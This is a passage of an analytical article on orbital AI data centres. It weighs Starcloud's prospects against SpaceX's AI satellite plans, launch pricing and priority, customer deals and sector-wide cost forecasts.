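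SpaceX is building a factory in Bastrop, Texas, which it says could let it produce and launch "thousands of AI satellites starting as soon as late 2027". The first satellite is also due in late 2027, according to Open Magazine's *SpaceX-Nvidia Orbital AI Supercomputer*, so thousands are unlikely to follow until SpaceX has tested it. But even 1,000 AI1s would supply 120 megawatts on average, 7,500 times the power of the two Starcloud-2s. SpaceX also plans to make its own AI chips in a joint project with Tesla.

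Starmind isn't yet a business. SpaceX, which bought Musk's AI company xAI in early 2026, earns its computing income from data centres on the ground. SpaceWar found $23.85 billion of servers and networking equipment in the accounts SpaceX published before its flotation, but no orbital data centres. Since then SpaceX has gained a licence and a chip design from Nvidia, though it still has no AI satellite in orbit.

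### A supplier that is also a rival

SpaceX can launch its own satellites at cost, while Starcloud has to pay whatever SpaceX charges. Johnston admitted to MCJ that SpaceX would have lower costs for this reason. If a launch cost SpaceX $100 per kilogram and it charged Starcloud $500, launching three tonnes would cost Starcloud $1.2 million more than it would cost SpaceX. Spread over a satellite's five-year life, the difference is about 14 cents per kilowatt-hour, or 11% of the price of computing on the ground in the model by Nishball and colleagues.

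SpaceX also controls when Starcloud can launch. In its flotation prospectus, quoted in Basenor's *SpaceX S-1 Filing* (2026), SpaceX told investors that it "may prioritize our own launch payloads" over those of other customers to achieve its orbital computing goals. This wording allows SpaceX to put itself first but doesn't commit it to doing so, although Basenor calls it a binding statement of intent. SpaceX already uses most Falcon 9 flights for Starlink, whose share rose from 54% in 2020 to about 79% in 2026, according to 中财网's *SpaceX火箭优先自用Starlink 卫星公司发射排至2029* (2026), a Chinese financial news report.

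Other companies are in the same position. Canales (2026) argues in *Every Constellation Is Now a Starship Derivative* that launch capacity now limits satellite constellations more than money or radio spectrum does.

SpaceX has previously launched broadband satellites for OneWeb and Amazon, both direct competitors of its Starlink service. Johnston told SpaceNews that SpaceX was keen to find customers for Starship and for its communications business, and Starcloud would be a customer of both.

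Whether SpaceX keeps selling launches to rivals will probably depend on how else it could use the rocket. At $500 per kilogram, a Starship carrying 100 tonnes of Starcloud-3s would bring in a single payment of $50 million. The same mass of AI1s would supply an average of 5.6 megawatts, which could earn about $70 million a year at the revenue Nishball and colleagues estimate for AI capacity. SpaceX would have to pay for the satellites and chips from that revenue, so the difference in profit would be much smaller. Still, while Starship flights are scarce, SpaceX has a good reason to use them itself.

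Forethought thinks that by the time Starship flies often, chip production may limit orbital computing more than launches do. SpaceX could then have more launch capacity than its own AI satellites could fill, and would want to carry other companies' cargo. That would help Starcloud only if its customers had been able to buy chips.

### Would SpaceX leave room for an independent host?

Johnston expects SpaceX to use its orbital computing mainly for xAI and Tesla. He told SpaceNews that SpaceX was less likely to offer "infrastructure and energy as a service", in which a cloud company uses someone else's satellites to sell computing to its own customers. Starcloud wants to be in that business, renting out what GeekWire calls a "box" for partners' chips.

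He told MCJ that the companies that might want such a box have no space business, and named Microsoft, Meta, Oracle, Google and smaller cloud companies such as Crusoe, CoreWeave and Lambda. When they can't expand fast enough on the ground, he said, they can buy computing from SpaceX, build satellites themselves or work with a company like Starcloud. Google was an odd inclusion, since it had announced Project Suncatcher a month before the interview.

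SpaceX's dealings with Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and competes with xAI, are the best test of this argument. SpaceX disclosed in its prospectus (quoted in Willison, 2026) that Anthropic would pay it $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 for computing in its ground data centres. That is $15 billion a year, and everything Starcloud has raised since 2024 would cover about 11 days of these payments.

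SpaceX is willing to sell computing on a huge scale, even to a direct competitor of its own AI business, and it may do the same in orbit. xAI announced that Anthropic had "expressed interest" in helping to develop several gigawatts of orbital computing. An expression of interest isn't a contract, but Starcloud's agreement with Crusoe apparently isn't one either.

Other evidence partly supports Johnston. SpaceX wrote in the prospectus that it gives outside customers access to "select compute capacity", alongside its own AI work. Dotan (2026) reports that SpaceX estimates its potential market at $2.4 trillion in AI infrastructure and $22.7 trillion in business applications. Such estimates are mostly salesmanship, but they suggest that SpaceX sees a larger opportunity in selling its own AI products.

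He could therefore still be right that SpaceX will keep most of its capacity for itself, but that wouldn't protect Starcloud from competition. If SpaceX builds even a tenth of its planned constellation and sells half of that capacity, it will have 50,000 satellites serving outside customers.

The narrower claim about hosting is stronger. SpaceX says AI1 can carry computing modules "from any provider", so it could technically rent satellites to customers who supply their own chips, but it doesn't appear to have offered this. A cloud company that already has chips, software and customers may prefer renting a satellite to buying computing power from a competitor.

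A customer that competes with SpaceX may also worry about being cut off, since either side can end the Anthropic agreements with 90 days' notice. Choosing Starcloud wouldn't remove that dependence, because SpaceX would still launch the satellites and carry their data, and it could raise its prices or delay replacements. To offer hosting independent of SpaceX, Starcloud would need an alternative rocket and laser network.

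### How rivals reduce their dependence

Owning a rocket gives a company the most control, but developing one takes a lot of time and money. Blue Origin worked on New Glenn for more than a decade before its first flight in 2025, and the rocket may still be too expensive. Forethought points out that Blue Origin has shelved its work on a reusable upper stage, so each flight discards an expensive part of the rocket. Cowboy Space has to do similar work with far less money.

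Google has taken a cheaper route by ordering a launch from Blue Origin. It still has ties to SpaceX, in which it has held shares since 2015. Broadband Breakfast cites a May report that Google's parent company, Alphabet, was discussing launches with SpaceX too. Having two possible suppliers should help Google bargain.

Other buyers also seem confident that the grounded New Glenn will fly again. On 25 November Blue Origin announced that the satellite maker EnduroSat had ordered two flights for its own customers. Starcloud could place a similar order for satellites the size of Starcloud-2. Starcloud-3 would need a redesign first, which would take money and time from the rest of the programme.

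The Chinese state can provide both money and rockets, so the Three-Body programme doesn't depend on SpaceX. But government support doesn't make launches cheap, and Forethought doesn't expect China's Long March 9, which is closer to Starship in size, to fly before 2030–2033.

American government support would help Starcloud less. Military contracts could pay for satellites, but SpaceX also said in its prospectus that it might prioritise its own payloads over additional government contracts.

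### Which of Starcloud's advantages can last

Starcloud's flight data will soon lose most of its value. If Starcloud-1 averages 80 watts, its H100 will have run for at most about 2,000 hours by December 2027. The 72 GPUs on the first Starmind satellite would together pass that total in 28 hours. Starcloud will still have more than two years of records on how one chip ages in orbit, and Starcloud-2 should add data on cooling. SpaceX already knows far more than Starcloud about operating satellites in general.

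Starcloud's partnership with Nvidia is also less exclusive than it looked in March, because Nvidia has since designed a larger system with SpaceX. Orbital wants to use the smaller module that Nvidia is developing with Starcloud. Starcloud can expect early access and engineering help from Nvidia, but probably not protection from competitors, because Nvidia gains by selling chips to all three companies.

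Crusoe and AWS could be more valuable partners. Once a cloud company has adapted its equipment to Starcloud's satellite and tested it in orbit, switching to another host would mean repeating some of that work. For now, this advantage depends on one satellite that hasn't launched. AWS could also have an alternative host in Blue Origin, which is owned by the founder of Amazon, AWS's parent company.

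Starcloud may also lose the cost advantage that Johnston says it will have over every large cloud company except SpaceX. Microsoft or Meta could buy a Starship flight at the same price as Starcloud, and might get a discount for ordering more. They lack a satellite design, so Starcloud would stay ahead only while designing one remained difficult, or while the cloud companies preferred to leave the work to a specialist.

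Starcloud's willingness to host other companies' hardware is the advantage it is most likely to keep. It has no AI model or cloud service large enough to compete with its customers, while SpaceX and Google have both. But other startups could also offer neutral hosting, and customers may care more about price. A binding contract from a large cloud company would show that customers value a neutral host.

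### Doubts about the whole sector

Some critics doubt that orbital computing will become a large business for anyone. SoftBank's Masayoshi Son has dismissed it, and the BCG team and Amanda Peterson Corio of Google, which is funding Suncatcher, have questioned the costs of computing in orbit. Broadband Breakfast cites analysts at the property company JLL, who expect orbital data centres to complement those on the ground. They think satellites could do energy-intensive work that can wait, while data centres on the ground handle work that needs an immediate answer. That would leave Starcloud a smaller market than Johnston describes.

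Musk, the best-known optimist, said at Davos in January 2026 that space would be the cheapest place for AI within two or three years and that orbit would hold more AI capacity than Earth within five, The Next Web reported. The same article contrasts these forecasts with the risk warnings in SpaceX's filing.

The five-year forecast is not credible. Forethought cites estimates of about 100 gigawatts of new data centres on the ground by 2030. Matching that would take about 670,000 AI1 satellites, even at peak power. At 100 tonnes per Starship, SpaceX would need more than 14,000 flights, or about 13 a day from the start of 2028 to the end of 2030.

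Forethought's own forecast is more cautious and better supported. Forethought expects orbital data centres to remain a very small share of computing before 2030, but thinks much or even most new capacity could go into space during the 2030s. This assumes AI doesn't transform the economy first. In Forethought's slower scenario, Starship becomes rapidly reusable in mid-2030, and about 1,100 launches in 2031 put roughly 4 gigawatts into orbit.

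SpaceX could wait that long, because its Starlink service and ground data centres bring in billions of dollars a year. Starcloud would have to make the money it raised in 2026 last until Starship could launch Starcloud-3s in large numbers, in mid-2030 or later.
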